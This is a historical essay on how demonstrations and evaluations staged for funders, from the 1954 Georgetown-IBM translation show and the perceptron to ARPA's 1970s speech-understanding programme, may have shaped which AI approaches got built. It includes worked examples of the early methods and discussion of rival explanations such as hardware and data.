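# How demonstrations chosen to impress funders shape which kinds of AI get built

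## Who pays for AI research, and what they are shown

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds systems to do what people need intelligence for, such as understanding language, learning, reasoning and solving problems. Researchers have seldom been able to pay for this expensive work themselves, so since the 1950s they have depended on government agencies, company executives, investors and donors. Many of these funders are not specialists, so researchers show them things like a program that translates sentences, a car that steers itself, or a top score in a ranking.

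Over the same decades, the field changed its paradigm more than once. A paradigm is a general approach to building AI, with its own methods, tools and idea of progress. In symbolic AI, the mainstream from the 1960s to the mid-1980s, researchers write knowledge as explicit rules and symbols that a program manipulates. Statistical methods instead estimate a model's parameters from data. Neural networks, the statistical methods that now dominate, pass numbers through many layers of such parameters. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding actions or answers that score well. It is hard to tell whether the demonstrations contributed to these changes or whether the same kinds of AI would have become dominant anyway.

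### Who has paid

Private money came first. In 1955 the mathematician John McCarthy and three colleagues asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer workshop on machine intelligence at Dartmouth College. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of US government support for computing, the foundation's officers were sceptical but gave $7,500. IBM also backed early work but became less supportive, and an internal report of about 1960 opposed broad support for AI. Meanwhile the US Air Force and the Office of Naval Research were funding Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's work on programs that imitated human problem solving.

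The scale of funding changed in 1962, when the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later renamed DARPA) opened an office for information processing. One of its projects, at MIT, spent roughly a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. DARPA provided most US support for AI from the 1960s through the 1990s. A DARPA official interviewed in CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* still lists AI among the main concerns of the agency's information office.

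The terms got stricter in 1969, though, when Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which confined the Defense Department to research with "direct and apparent" military use. DARPA's managers began asking for interim reports and tangible results. In 1983 the agency announced Strategic Computing, a ten-year programme planned to cost $1 billion. Federal spending on AI rose from about $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, according to the National Research Council, and the programme also attracted industry and venture capital.

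Church (2017) observed in *Emerging trends* that companies were by then putting more money into speech and language research than governments were through grants, though with products more firmly in mind. Since 2019 the large cloud providers, which rent out computing power, have also invested in AI laboratories, partly by providing it to them.

Funders also present research to audiences of their own. In May 2016, DARPA filled the Pentagon's central courtyard with displays from more than 60 of its programmes, hoping that the military services would adopt the technology (DARPA, 2016). A programme manager who asks researchers for something to show may need it for a meeting with superiors.

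### Demonstrations, benchmarks and common task evaluations

A demonstration shows a system on examples chosen beforehand, and the audience judges it by the impression it makes. For example, SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT around 1970, took typed English commands about toy blocks on a simulated table. Winograd's web page on *SHRDLU* reproduces its demo dialogue, which opens with a request to pick up a big red block, and the program does so. A viewer learns that SHRDLU can handle these sentences, but not what share of other people's sentences it could handle or whether a rival program would do better.

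A benchmark is a fixed task with data and a scoring rule, which anyone can use to compare systems. *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) lists MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, among the popular benchmarks. The system names the digit in each image, and its score is the share it gets right. Researchers can run the test themselves as often as they like, which is convenient but also lets them keep adjusting a system until it suits those particular images.

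In a common task evaluation a funder sets the task, all teams share data, and a neutral body scores them on unseen examples. Liberman (2016), in *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science*, credits DARPA with inventing the arrangement in the 1980s to get past roadblocks in translation and speech recognition. Document search gives a simple case. The organisers assemble a library, a set of test queries, and human judgements of which documents are relevant to each query. Every team's system ranks the library for every query, and the organisers compute two numbers:

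- precision = relevant documents returned ÷ all documents returned
- recall = relevant documents returned ÷ all relevant documents in the library

Suppose the library holds ten relevant documents and a system returns eight documents, six of them relevant. Precision is 6/8, or 75%, and recall is 6/10, or 60%. If the same system returns twenty documents, including nine of the ten relevant ones, recall rises to 90% and precision falls to 45%. An organiser who cares about recall could pick a different winner from one who cares about precision. Church and Hestness add that this seldom happens, because the better system is usually better across the whole range of trade-offs between the two.

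NIST's *Researchers Share Useful Lessons Learned in Evaluating Emerging Technologies* opens with a joke familiar to executives and venture capitalists: "Any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from a rigged demo." NIST, the US standards institute, had spent five years as DARPA's independent evaluator of devices such as speech translators for soldiers. Even so, its team described balancing realistic test conditions against conditions that showed a system at its best.

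### What it was like to be judged

Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023), in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, interviewed 26 language researchers between November 2022 and May 2023 about how their field had changed. The older ones remembered a small community funded by "patient money", DARPA grants that required no deliverables. They showed toy systems to one another and to sponsors, and nobody measured how well the systems performed. "The performance metrics were, 'Oh my God it does that?'", one recalled. The same person said that after Anthony Tether became DARPA's director in 2001, the attitude was "show me the metrics".

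This is good evidence of how the change felt but weaker evidence of when it happened. All three phrases come from one person, interviewee 21 in the study by Gururaja and colleagues. Funders had also become less patient well before 2001. They had been demanding tangible results since around 1969, and in the mid-1980s Charles Wayne, a DARPA manager, revived speech and language funding by building it around evaluation. Church and Hestness even say that no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time.

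The interviewees also disagreed about whether the change was a loss. Some missed an agency that would pay for a wild idea because no machine had done it before. Others thought measurement had rescued the field from methods that people admired for their elegance but that performed badly. Church and Hestness make a similar case for scores, arguing that without them the highest-paid person in the room often won the debate.

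Sociologists have also studied demonstrations, mostly commercial ones. In a chapter of *Tech* (2023), edited by Eckel, Ernst and Schröter, Claude Rosental describes a 2020 investment summit in Jerusalem whose registered participants included 1,200 entrepreneurs and 470 venture capitalists. One start-up presented a Wi-Fi box that could detect falls. The founder told the audience to expect "an interesting event". An actor playing an 80-year-old then walked to a sofa, sat down, got up and fell over, and screens showed an alert going to his son's phone and a call for an ambulance. The demonstration lasted three minutes and nine seconds. The audience could not learn from it how often the box missed a fall or called an ambulance when nobody had fallen.

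Rosental argues more broadly that demos served purposes beyond proof. Investors used them to help decide where to put money, politicians used them to associate themselves with progress, and journalists used them to get pictures. The ASA Culture Section's *New Book Summary* (2021) similarly describes Rosental's book *The Demonstration Society* as treating demonstrations as forms of exchange as well as persuasion. If that is right, a demonstration can bring in money without convincing anyone of a technical claim.

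Wally Smith, who wrote *The Misrepresentation of Use in Technology Demonstrations* (2004), later called the software demo a "theatre of use". The demonstrator plays a user in a workplace that does not yet exist and invites the audience to imagine the rest. Smith and Rosental studied people selling products, so their findings apply to research funding only by analogy, though the analogy is close when the funder is an investor.

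### Interpretability and verifiability

A demonstration gives most weight to what the audience can see or the judges can count. Some properties of an AI system are hard to show this way.

Interpretability is how well people can understand why a system produced its output. A program that prints the rules it applied is much more interpretable than a neural network with billions of parameters. Accuracy scores don't measure interpretability. Church and Hestness complain that their colleagues had come to treat opacity almost as a feature, a sign that machine learning was so powerful that nobody needed to discuss how it worked.

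An output is verifiable if someone can check that particular answer. Anyone can confirm that 7 × 13 = 91, however the factors were found, and a program can check a mathematical proof line by line. A system is verifiable if someone can show that it will always stay within a stated specification, for instance that a braking controller will never accelerate towards an obstacle. Even a completely opaque program can produce answers that anyone can check, but checking a thousand of them does not establish what the program will do next.

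### Certifying and redirecting

A demonstration can attract funding. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) notes that the prestige of beating a human champion drew corporate sponsors to chess hardware in decades when special-purpose machines rarely made commercial sense. A demonstration can also decide between rival approaches, if the funder backs whichever did best. And it can change the research itself, once researchers begin to build whatever will demonstrate well. One interviewee told Gururaja and colleagues that the immediate goal of a typical paper was now "to get another 2%" and the boldface entry in the results table.

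A demonstration certifies work when it wins support for research already under way, and redirects work when it changes what researchers do next. DARPA's day at the Pentagon was meant to certify, since the programmes on display were already running. A single event can do both. The National Research Council found that when DARPA held yearly speech recognition tests, every participant quickly adopted the most successful techniques. The tests therefore certified the leaders' work and redirected everyone else's. Only redirection directly affects which kinds of AI get built, although certification repeated for long enough can leave the alternatives without support.

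### Evidence for a cause

The order of events is the easiest thing to check. If a funder committed the money before seeing a demonstration, the demonstration did not secure it. The Rockefeller Foundation funded the Dartmouth workshop without seeing a machine, based on a written proposal and the reputation of Claude Shannon, one of its signatories. But a demonstration's coming before a grant is weak evidence by itself that it led to the grant, because many other things also happen before a grant.

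Documents that record a change of plan are much better evidence of a funder's influence. In the Dartmouth correspondence, for example, Robert Morison, an officer of the Rockefeller Foundation, pressed McCarthy and Shannon to widen the list of participants, and they came back with a wider proposal. Crediting a demonstration with the same influence would call for a similar paper trail: a plan from before the demonstration, a different plan from after it, and a stated reason for the change.

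The strongest evidence that demonstrations shape AI research would be a working approach that researchers dropped because it demonstrated poorly. Robotics at the Stanford Research Institute comes close. Its robot Shakey led to lasting advances in planning and machine vision. But after two sceptical reviews of AI in the early 1970s, one British and one American, DARPA moved money from robotics to work with nearer-term military uses. Robotics was still producing results, but it lost support because of expert reviews and a change in what DARPA wanted, so the case is better evidence for the influence of funders than for that of demonstrations.

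### Rival explanations

Hardware is the most developed rival explanation. Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks are the main example. Most of the necessary algorithms existed by the end of the 1980s, but neural networks need enormous numbers of simple multiplications done in parallel, and ordinary processors of the time worked through instructions largely one after another. Much of the special AI hardware of the period suited logic programming instead. In the 2000s, researchers began training networks on graphics processors, which were designed for video games. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats; a year later another team solved the same task with two cores and four graphics processors.

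Some of the researchers whom Gururaja and colleagues interviewed instead blame the delay on funders who would not support ideas that scored poorly at first. Both this account and Hooker's can be partly true, since a network without enough computing power will also score poorly. The graphics chip supports Hooker's account because it came from the games market, so AI funders' taste cannot explain its arrival. But Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether a losing idea would have succeeded on other machines.

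Hardware also depends partly on AI research. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can influence chip design and that the dominant paradigm shapes the tools people build. Once a kind of AI has attracted money, manufacturers make chips for it. Most current language models use a network design called the Transformer, and *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the worry that hardware tuned to it could leave alternatives without efficient machines to run on. One such alternative is text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in steps. An impressive demonstration might therefore affect which kinds of AI get built several years later by changing the hardware, in which case hardware and demonstrations are not separate explanations.

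The effect of data is even harder to isolate. Interactive AI Magazine's introduction to Liberman and Wayne's history of language technology credits DARPA's targets, multiyear funding and common tasks, along with growing data sets and rapidly increasing computing power. *Language resources, intelligence, and community* (Liberman 2018) describes the common task as combining shared training data, shared scoring and frequent meetings. An approach that did well under those conditions may have owed its success more to the data than to the contest.

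Another possible explanation is that the winning approach was better and the demonstration merely let people see it. Merit is the natural explanation when an approach wins on many tests set by different people for different purposes, but it is less convincing when the approach wins only on the measure that one funder picked.

Funders may already know what they want to support before they see a demonstration. In 1956 Newell and Simon reported at Dartmouth on their work, which had just produced the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. The Air Force had paid for the program's development, so the Pentagon's support did not begin with seeing it work. AI work stayed modest in scale until 1962, when large-scale money arrived with a new ARPA office under J.C.R. Licklider. He held that AI was a key to advanced command-and-control systems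 and supported a broad range of work on it.

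## Two public showings of the 1950s: machine translation and the perceptron

On 7 January 1954, two years before the Dartmouth workshop, IBM invited reporters to its New York headquarters to watch a computer translate Russian. An operator who knew no Russian punched sentences onto cards and fed them into an IBM 701, which covered about the area of a tennis court and rented for $15,000 a month. Seconds later the printer produced lines such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." The *New York Times* ran the story on its front page the next morning.

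The idea came from Léon Dostert, who ran the Institute of Languages and Linguistics at Georgetown University. He had been Eisenhower's wartime interpreter and had set up the simultaneous interpretation at the Nuremberg trials. The historian John Hutchins writes in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that Dostert went to the first conference on machine translation, at MIT in June 1952, as a sceptic and left convinced that the field needed a working experiment more than theory. He took the plan to Thomas Watson, the head of IBM and an old friend. Dostert's colleague Paul Garvin worked out the linguistic rules, and IBM's Peter Sheridan programmed them. Hutchins thinks Dostert's most important aim was probably to attract funds for research at Georgetown.

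The people who wanted the money also chose the sentences, a little over 60 in all. Nobody outside the project submitted any, and no score was kept. The program had six rules and a dictionary of just 250 items, counting stems and endings separately.

Dostert was fairly open about the experiment's scale. He called it a "Kitty Hawk", after the Wright brothers' first flight, and said it was not yet possible to put a Russian book in at one end and get an English one out at the other. But he also predicted that machines might be translating in important areas of several languages within five years, perhaps three, and told reporters that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), accurately described the translated sentences as "easily readable English".

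### How the program chose a word

Each dictionary entry gave a Russian word, stem or ending, at most two English equivalents, and up to three codes. The first code told the program which rule to apply. The other two were markers for the rules of neighbouring entries to find. Reporters liked the example of *ugla*, which the program split into a stem and an ending:

| Entry | First equivalent | Second equivalent | First code | Second code | Third code |
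|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ugl- | coal | angle | 121 | none | 25 |
| -a | of | (blank) | 131 | 222 | 25 |

The program worked from left to right:

1. Code 121 on *ugl-* means: check the second code of the next entry, and take the first equivalent if it is 221 or the second if it is 222. The ending *-a* carries 222, so the program picks "angle".
2. Code 131 on *-a* means: check the third code of the entry before. If it is 23, take the second equivalent and keep the word order. Otherwise take the first equivalent and reverse the order. The stem carries 25, so the program takes "of" and puts it in front.

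The result is "of angle". The word *uglya* has the same stem but ends in *-ya*. That ending has to have the code 221, and the first rule then gives "coal".

The program needed no context to interpret *ugl*, because Russian has separate words for angle and coal, and their endings already tell them apart. *Newsweek* nevertheless reported that Garvin had found rules of context and syntax for interpreting *ugl*.

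Other words really were ambiguous, and for these Garvin fitted the dictionary to the sentences. The verb *yavlyayetsya* can mean "appears" or "constitutes", among other things, and the program chose between these two by a code on the preceding word. Garvin gave "Vladimir" the code for "appears", which produced "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning", and "law" the code for "constitutes", which produced "Penal law constitutes an important section of legislation". The program would therefore have used "constitutes" even in a sentence about a law appearing in a newspaper. In a sentence about the science of oxygen compounds, the subject of the verb is "science", but Garvin put the code on "compounds" because that word was next to the verb. Hutchins calls this "a bit of trickery".

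Most of the sentences were about chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as "Starch is produced out of potatoes." The program had some generality for these, since Garvin could have added more substances to the dictionary and translated more sentences of the same shape. It had almost none for the sentences on law, politics and daily life, which journalists preferred to quote because their readers could judge the English. None of the sentences contained a negative, a question or a subordinate clause.

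Members of the Georgetown group later denied that they had rigged anything, and said that the program had really run and generated the output. Hutchins accepts this only for the chemistry sentences. Rival research groups were harsher at the time. They disliked hearing about research from newspapers and suspected that the machine had simply stored whole sentences.

### The money that followed

Dostert got his money, but it is not clear that the demonstration was the reason. Hutchins's longer article describes funds from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) as the immediate result, but Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, says that Georgetown had no official support until June 1956. The later date is better supported, since it matches the list of grants in *Language and Machines* (1966), a report by the government's Automatic Language Processing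 Advisory Committee (ALPAC). The list dates Georgetown's first grant to 29 June 1956, almost two and a half years after the demonstration. The National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded the $100,000 grant, but $65,000 of it came from the CIA. By 1963 the project had received about $1.7 million, nearly all of it from the CIA.

In those two and a half years, Soviet researchers had taken up machine translation, and Hutchins reports that their interest seemed at the time to have prompted the American grant. The New York show may have encouraged that interest. Dimitrij Panov, a Soviet institute director, visited IBM in early 1954 and apparently saw a demonstration. His survey that October of the prospects for computing persuaded the KGB to support translation research, and by 1956 his institute had a prototype that translated English into Russian. If these links hold, the show helped Georgetown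 get its grant by encouraging Soviet research. Dostert also had a more direct route to the money, since he had worked for the CIA's wartime predecessor and was a good friend of the CIA's director, Allen Dulles.

Other groups received money sooner. See (1964) records that the first federal grant for a translation research project went to MIT in October 1954, the same year as the demonstration, and was worth $18,700. It came from the NSF. Hutchins credits the demonstration with stimulating work at MIT, the University of Washington, Cambridge and Milan. But he also writes that MIT hired a researcher to study the subject in 1951, and that a Defense Department official at the 1952 conference expected his department, and probably other agencies, to pay for projects. The demonstration probably made it easier to spend money on an idea that officials already liked. In 1957 Dostert wrote in *Brief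 History Of Machine Translation Research* that the field had "achieved academic and scientific respectability". A report by the US House of Representatives (1960) still described the demonstration, with its 250 words and six rules, to Congress as the first success.

The demonstration's reputation outlasted its method. With the 1956 grant Dostert assembled more than twenty researchers, who studied Garvin's coding for a few months and then dropped it. By January 1957 four groups were trying different approaches in what Dostert called "free competition". Garvin led one group, which used a new method based on how the words in a sentence depend on one another, but the project eventually adopted another group's method. In Moscow, Panov's team also chose translations by checking neighbouring words, but unlike Garvin it marked each word in the dictionary as a noun, verb or adjective, which made its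 system much easier to extend.

The demonstration therefore gave machine translation legitimacy as a research subject without leading anyone to adopt the technique it used. It may still have influenced what researchers aimed for. Hutchins argues that such fluent output left many of them assuming that they should pursue high-quality automatic translation, and that tools to help human translators were not worth building. This is a historian's judgement rather than a documented change of plan, and the ambition predated the demonstration. The mathematician Warren Weaver had proposed translation by computer in a widely circulated memorandum of 1949.

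### The ALPAC report

By the mid-1960s the US government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and closely related work. The Defense Department, the CIA and the NSF wanted advice on what to do next, so in 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up a committee, ALPAC, under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories. Pierce, whose committee criticized machine translation research, made a similar attack on speech recognition research in 1969.

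ALPAC printed four recent systems' translations of passages from a Russian article on space biology. One system, essentially Georgetown's, left many Russian words untranslated and turned guinea pigs into "the maritime piglets". For comparison, the committee printed eleven sentences from the 1954 experiment, such as "TNT is produced from coal", and remarked that they were more readable. It called the early results "deceptively encouraging".

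Hutchins considers the comparison invalid. Garvin had written the 1954 dictionary for a small set of known sentences, while the later systems had to translate whatever a Russian biologist had written. The 1954 program was a "showcase" and not a prototype, so its fluency could not serve as a standard for other systems. Hutchins is right that the two sets of output do not show whether the technology had got worse.

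But the committee knew that it was comparing unlike things, so the passage reads better as a warning about demonstrations than as a measurement of progress. The committee described the 1954 text as "simple, or selected", and added in a footnote that excellent output on such text had no practical significance. An earlier draft, Pierce (1965), defended the pioneers against a commentator who had called them "charlatans and crooks".

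ALPAC instead based its case on reading tests, costs and the supply of translators. In one study, people read physics documents in either raw machine translation or human translation. Those with the machine version were 10% less accurate and 21% slower, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Human editors could improve the output, but editing eliminated the saving. The Air Force paid $36 per 1,000 Russian words for edited machine translation and $33 for outside human translators. The committee also found no shortage of translators. It concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

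American funding for translation largely ended after the report, but the committee had recommended supporting computational linguistics, the study of language by computer, as a science that should not be judged by its contribution to practical translation. Pierce suggested $2.5 to $3 million a year. He wanted the work done on a large scale, because experiments with miniature models of language had "proved seriously deceptive in the past".

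### The perceptron

The US Navy held a press event in Washington on 7 July 1958. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, presented the perceptron, an early neural network. He imagined it as a purpose-built machine, but for the first showing he simulated it on an IBM 704 at the US Weather Bureau, according to Guinness World Records' *First artificial neural network*. The program received cards with squares marked on the left or the right, and after about fifty trials it could tell the two kinds apart.

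That task is much easier than translating a sentence, but Rosenblatt had not written a rule for it. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. If the output is right, the weights stay the same. If it wrongly outputs "yes", it subtracts the inputs from the weights, and if it wrongly outputs "no", it adds them.

Suppose a perceptron has two inputs, one for a mark on the left of a card and one for a mark on the right, and "yes" means "right". Both weights start at 1, and the threshold is 0. A left-hand card has inputs (1, 0), so the total is 1 and the perceptron wrongly outputs "yes". Subtracting the inputs from the weights changes them to (0, 1). A left-hand card then gives a total of 0 and a right-hand card gives 1, so both answers are correct and learning stops.

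The press also heard predictions that went far beyond the card demonstration. The *New York Times* reported that the perceptron was the "embryo" of a machine the Navy expected to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* reports that the same paper ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself" a few days later.

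Rosenblatt then built the machine itself, the Mark I Perceptron, with 400 light sensors and small motors that turned dials to change the weights. michalbrennek (2026), in *The machine that learned too early*, reports that the machine learned to tell the letter X from the letter E perfectly after 20 examples. The Navy was already paying for the research when it called the press. KubeDojo's *The Perceptron*, an anonymous online history, dates the contract with the Office of Naval Research to July 1957, a year before the event. If that is right, the showing publicised funding that the Navy had already committed.

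### Why neural networks lost their funding

Within about a decade most of the support for neural networks had gone. The usual explanation is *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT, which proved that such machines could not do certain simple tasks. One is "exclusive or": say "yes" if exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*. The perceptron has to meet four conditions:

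- with neither input on, the total is 0 and the answer is "no", so 0 ≤ *t*
- with only the first on, the answer is "yes", so *a* > *t*
- with only the second on, the answer is "yes", so *b* > *t*
- with both on, the answer is "no", so *a* + *b* ≤ *t*

Adding the second and third conditions gives *a* + *b* > 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *a* + *b* > *t*, which contradicts the fourth condition. No weights satisfy all the conditions, so training cannot find any that do.

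The proof covers a network with a single layer of adjustable weights. A network with an added middle layer can easily compute "exclusive or", but in 1969 researchers had no good general method for training one. Minsky and Papert suspected that extending perceptrons in this way would also be sterile. The revival of neural networks in the 1980s, which brought a practical method for training several layers, counted against their guess.

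The sociologist Mikel Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, describes a controversy that was settled against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened twenty years later. In a later paper, he argues that the "official" reading of the debate, that neural networks had to be abandoned, came from the rise of symbolic AI as an institution with its own control over resources. Specialists had read the results in several ways. The later revival supports him on this point, since better training could not have overturned a proof that the approach was hopeless. His work is less useful for judging whether symbolic AI was better at the time. He assumes as a principle that technical superiority results from the end of a controversy and so cannot explain it, which rules out merit before he looks at the evidence.

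The difference in funding is a more concrete explanation. In his Communications of the ACM column *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, the historian Thomas Haigh notes that the Navy funded Rosenblatt's laboratory, while ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. Most of ARPA's money went to MIT and Stanford, where Minsky and John McCarthy favoured the symbolic approach. KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall* says that Olazaran quotes Marvin Denicoff, a Navy research director, on how much larger ARPA's support was. ARPA chose its laboratories without formal competitive review. Licklider, who made the early decisions, had been on the MIT faculty and later returned to it.

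Rosenblatt's rivals made promises as large as his. In a 1958 paper, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) argues that such predictions persuaded ARPA to fund them, although ARPA's large-scale support only began four years later, so the timing fits loosely. Still, extravagant claims clearly did not stop symbolic researchers from being funded, so Rosenblatt's publicity is a poor explanation for the backlash and for why neural networks lost out.

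A general loss of faith in AI does not explain it either. Haigh reports in a Communications of the ACM column that membership in the main American computing society's AI group roughly doubled between 1969 and 1973, then nearly tripled by mid-1978. Membership measures interest, not funding, but the field as a whole was clearly not shrinking.

Weak hardware, Hooker's explanation, must have mattered too. A perceptron with 400 sensors and motor-driven dials could not have become a useful vision system, however much the Navy liked it. But hardware improved throughout the 1960s, so its limits better explain why neural networks produced few results than why they lost support when they did.

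These explanations are reasonably compatible. Poor hardware and the lack of a training method kept neural networks from producing results that would have rebutted Minsky and Papert's criticisms, and their book gave sponsors a respectable reason to stop funding neural networks. ARPA's patronage best explains why symbolic AI could survive its own failed predictions while neural networks could not. ARPA funded people it knew, without a competition, so a perceptron had no chance to win that money by outperforming a symbolic program.

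## Speech recognition: from a target met in 1976 to scored competitions

In 1969 John Pierce of Bell Labs, who had chaired the ALPAC committee on machine translation, published a letter called "Whither Speech Recognition?" in an acoustics journal. Programs of the time could recognise about 100 spoken words with 95% accuracy, and researchers hoped to work up to ordinary speech. Pierce compared the field's attraction to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and wrote, "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamor." He added that the glamour blinded researchers as much as their funders.

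Pierce also had a technical argument. *Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2015), a short Japanese retrospective with the same title as Pierce's piece, summarises it. He argued that people catch only a little of what others say and guess the rest from what they know. On a noisy train, native English speakers can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot. A machine that could transcribe speech in general would therefore need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. Pierce also complained that researchers learned nothing certain from the systems they built, so their work was "an experience, not an experiment". Bell Labs stopped its research on speech recognition and resumed it some years later, when a researcher named Itakura came from the Japanese telephone company NTT.

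### ARPA's targets for 1976

ARPA nevertheless asked a group of specialists led by Allen Newell whether they could build, within three years, a system that understood 10,000 words from any number of speakers, in a noisy room and in real time. According to Bill Woods of the research company Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), the group answered after a couple of days that this was impossible, but that a more modest system in five years had a good chance. Woods gave this account at a meeting recorded in Science Applications, Inc.'s *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (1975).

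Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, give the specification that came out of this bargaining in 1971. The system should:

- accept connected speech, without pauses between words, from many cooperative speakers of General American
- work in a quiet room with a good microphone and slight tuning for each speaker
- handle a vocabulary of 1,000 words, with a highly artificial grammar and a narrow task
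- make fewer than 10% semantic errors
- take no more than a few times as long as the speech itself, on a computer that executed 100 million instructions per second
- be ready to demonstrate in 1976, "with a moderate chance of success"

A semantic error meant that the system got the request wrong. If someone asked a database for papers by a certain author and the program misrecognized a small word but still sent the right query, the result counted as correct.

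Unlike the audience for the 1954 translation demonstration, ARPA could check the results against a numerical target set five years in advance. But the researchers had helped set that target, and each team chose its own task and grammar.

The programme's plan agreed with much of what Pierce had said about hearing. Woods described experiments in which people tried to identify speech sounds from spectrograms, pictures of how a sound's energy is spread across frequencies. From the picture alone they got about 25% of the sounds wrong, even though they could name several candidates. When they could also look up which words fitted and consider what made sense, they identified 96% of the words. The ARPA teams therefore set out to give their programs knowledge of grammar and the topic as well as sounds, and they called the goal speech *understanding*.

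### Hearsay-II and Harpy

Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University built two systems that used this knowledge in very different ways.

Hearsay-II split speech recognition among separate programs called knowledge sources. One proposed syllables from the sounds, another proposed words from the syllables, and others checked the grammar or predicted the next word. They shared guesses only through a common store, the "blackboard", and a scheduler ran whichever step looked most promising. Erman and colleagues trace how the system processed the question "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" It tried to extend phrases beginning "are you" and "are Reddy" before it ran out of good alternatives and accepted the right sentence. It had to keep so many guesses because its evidence was poor. The first pass over the sounds proposed only about 75% of the words the speaker had said, and a correct word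 ranked on average between fourth and fifth among some 20 wrong ones.

Harpy did most of its processing before anyone spoke. A separate program combined the grammar, the pronunciations of every word and the rules for how neighbouring words run together into a single network. Every path through the network was one way of pronouncing one permitted sentence. A toy version allows six sentences, made up of "please help" followed by "me" or "us", and "please show" followed by "me" or "us" and then "everything" or "something". The program would replace each word with its possible pronunciations. The real task had a vocabulary of 1,011 words, and its network had 15,000 nodes and took 13 hours of computing to build.

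To recognise a sentence, Harpy searched the network from left to right:

1. It cut the recording into short segments and compared the first one with every node that could begin a sentence, giving each a score.
2. It kept the best path and any path whose score was within a set distance of the best. If three paths score 20, 18 and 9 and the distance is 5, the first two survive.
3. It extended the surviving paths to the nodes that could come next, scored them against the next segment, and dropped the weak ones again.
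4. At the end of the recording, it took the best complete path as the answer.

This method, called beam search, keeps many paths where the sounds are ambiguous and few where they are clear. Harpy typically had to compare only about 3% of the nodes. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014) reports that beam search remained the most widely used search method in the field for decades.

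Erman and colleagues reproduce the September 1976 results. BBN built HWIM, and SDC is the System Development Corporation. The fourth column gives the average number of words the grammar allowed next, a rough measure of how hard the task was. Hearsay-II has two values in some cells because its developers tried two grammars.

| System | Test sentences | Speakers | Possible next words | Semantic errors | Million instructions per second of speech |
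|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 184 | 5 | 33 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | 22 | 1 | 33 or 46 | 9% or 26% | 85 |
| HWIM | 124 | 3 | 196 | 56% | 500 |
| SDC | 54 | 1 | 105 | 76% | 92 |

Only Harpy clearly met the specification. HWIM's error rate was eleven times as high, but its grammar also left it about six times as many words to choose from at each point, so the ratio overstates how much worse it was. Erman and colleagues consider the two Carnegie Mellon systems, Harpy and Hearsay-II, directly comparable because they did the same task. However, Hearsay-II was tested on only 22 sentences. Its 9% error rate means two mistakes, and a third would have put it over the limit. Reddy, in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, reports a 16% error rate for Hearsay-II with the same simple grammar, on about 100 sentences from its training data.

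Erman and colleagues, who built Hearsay-II, offer three reasons for Harpy's win. Harpy was so efficient that it could keep paths that looked bad at first, which made it less likely to discard the right one. It had better rules for the joins between words, which they call an accident of how the two systems had developed. And its builders had tuned it much more, partly because each test run took little computing. Erman and colleagues expected Harpy's single network to cope badly with richer kinds of knowledge. Even though Hearsay-II had lost, other researchers were already adapting its blackboard design to interpret images and work out protein structures.

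Harpy also took its central idea from Dragon, a statistical system that James Baker, also at Carnegie Mellon, had demonstrated in April 1974. Dragon represented speech as a network with probabilities attached. Over a range of tasks it got 51% of sentences wrong, against 69% for the first version of Hearsay, but ran five to ten times more slowly. Harpy kept Dragon's network, left out the probabilities of moving from one node to the next, and searched only the promising paths. So a statistical program had beaten a symbolic one on accuracy within ARPA's own programme well before DARPA staged contests between the two approaches.

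### Why the funding ended anyway

Reddy called the programme one of the few cases in AI where a five-year prediction came true on time and within budget. ARPA nevertheless let it end without a successor. Pierce's letter is a poor explanation, since ARPA started the programme two years after he published it.

The test result cannot have been the reason either, because ARPA's Major Carlstrom told the researchers at the November 1975 workshop, ten months before the final demonstration, that the programme would end in another year. He said money was very tight and ARPA would probably find it hard to keep paying at the same level.

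A more likely reason is that the people judging the programme had changed. George Heilmeier became ARPA's director in January 1975 and wanted research with a definite military use. Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* quotes an April 1975 email in which J.C.R. Licklider, who again ran the information processing office, warned researchers that the agency was coming to "devalue basic research". Licklider also reported Heilmeier's complaint that none of the armed services was lined up to take over the speech programme's results. Heilmeier would support speech understanding if the military had a clear use for it.

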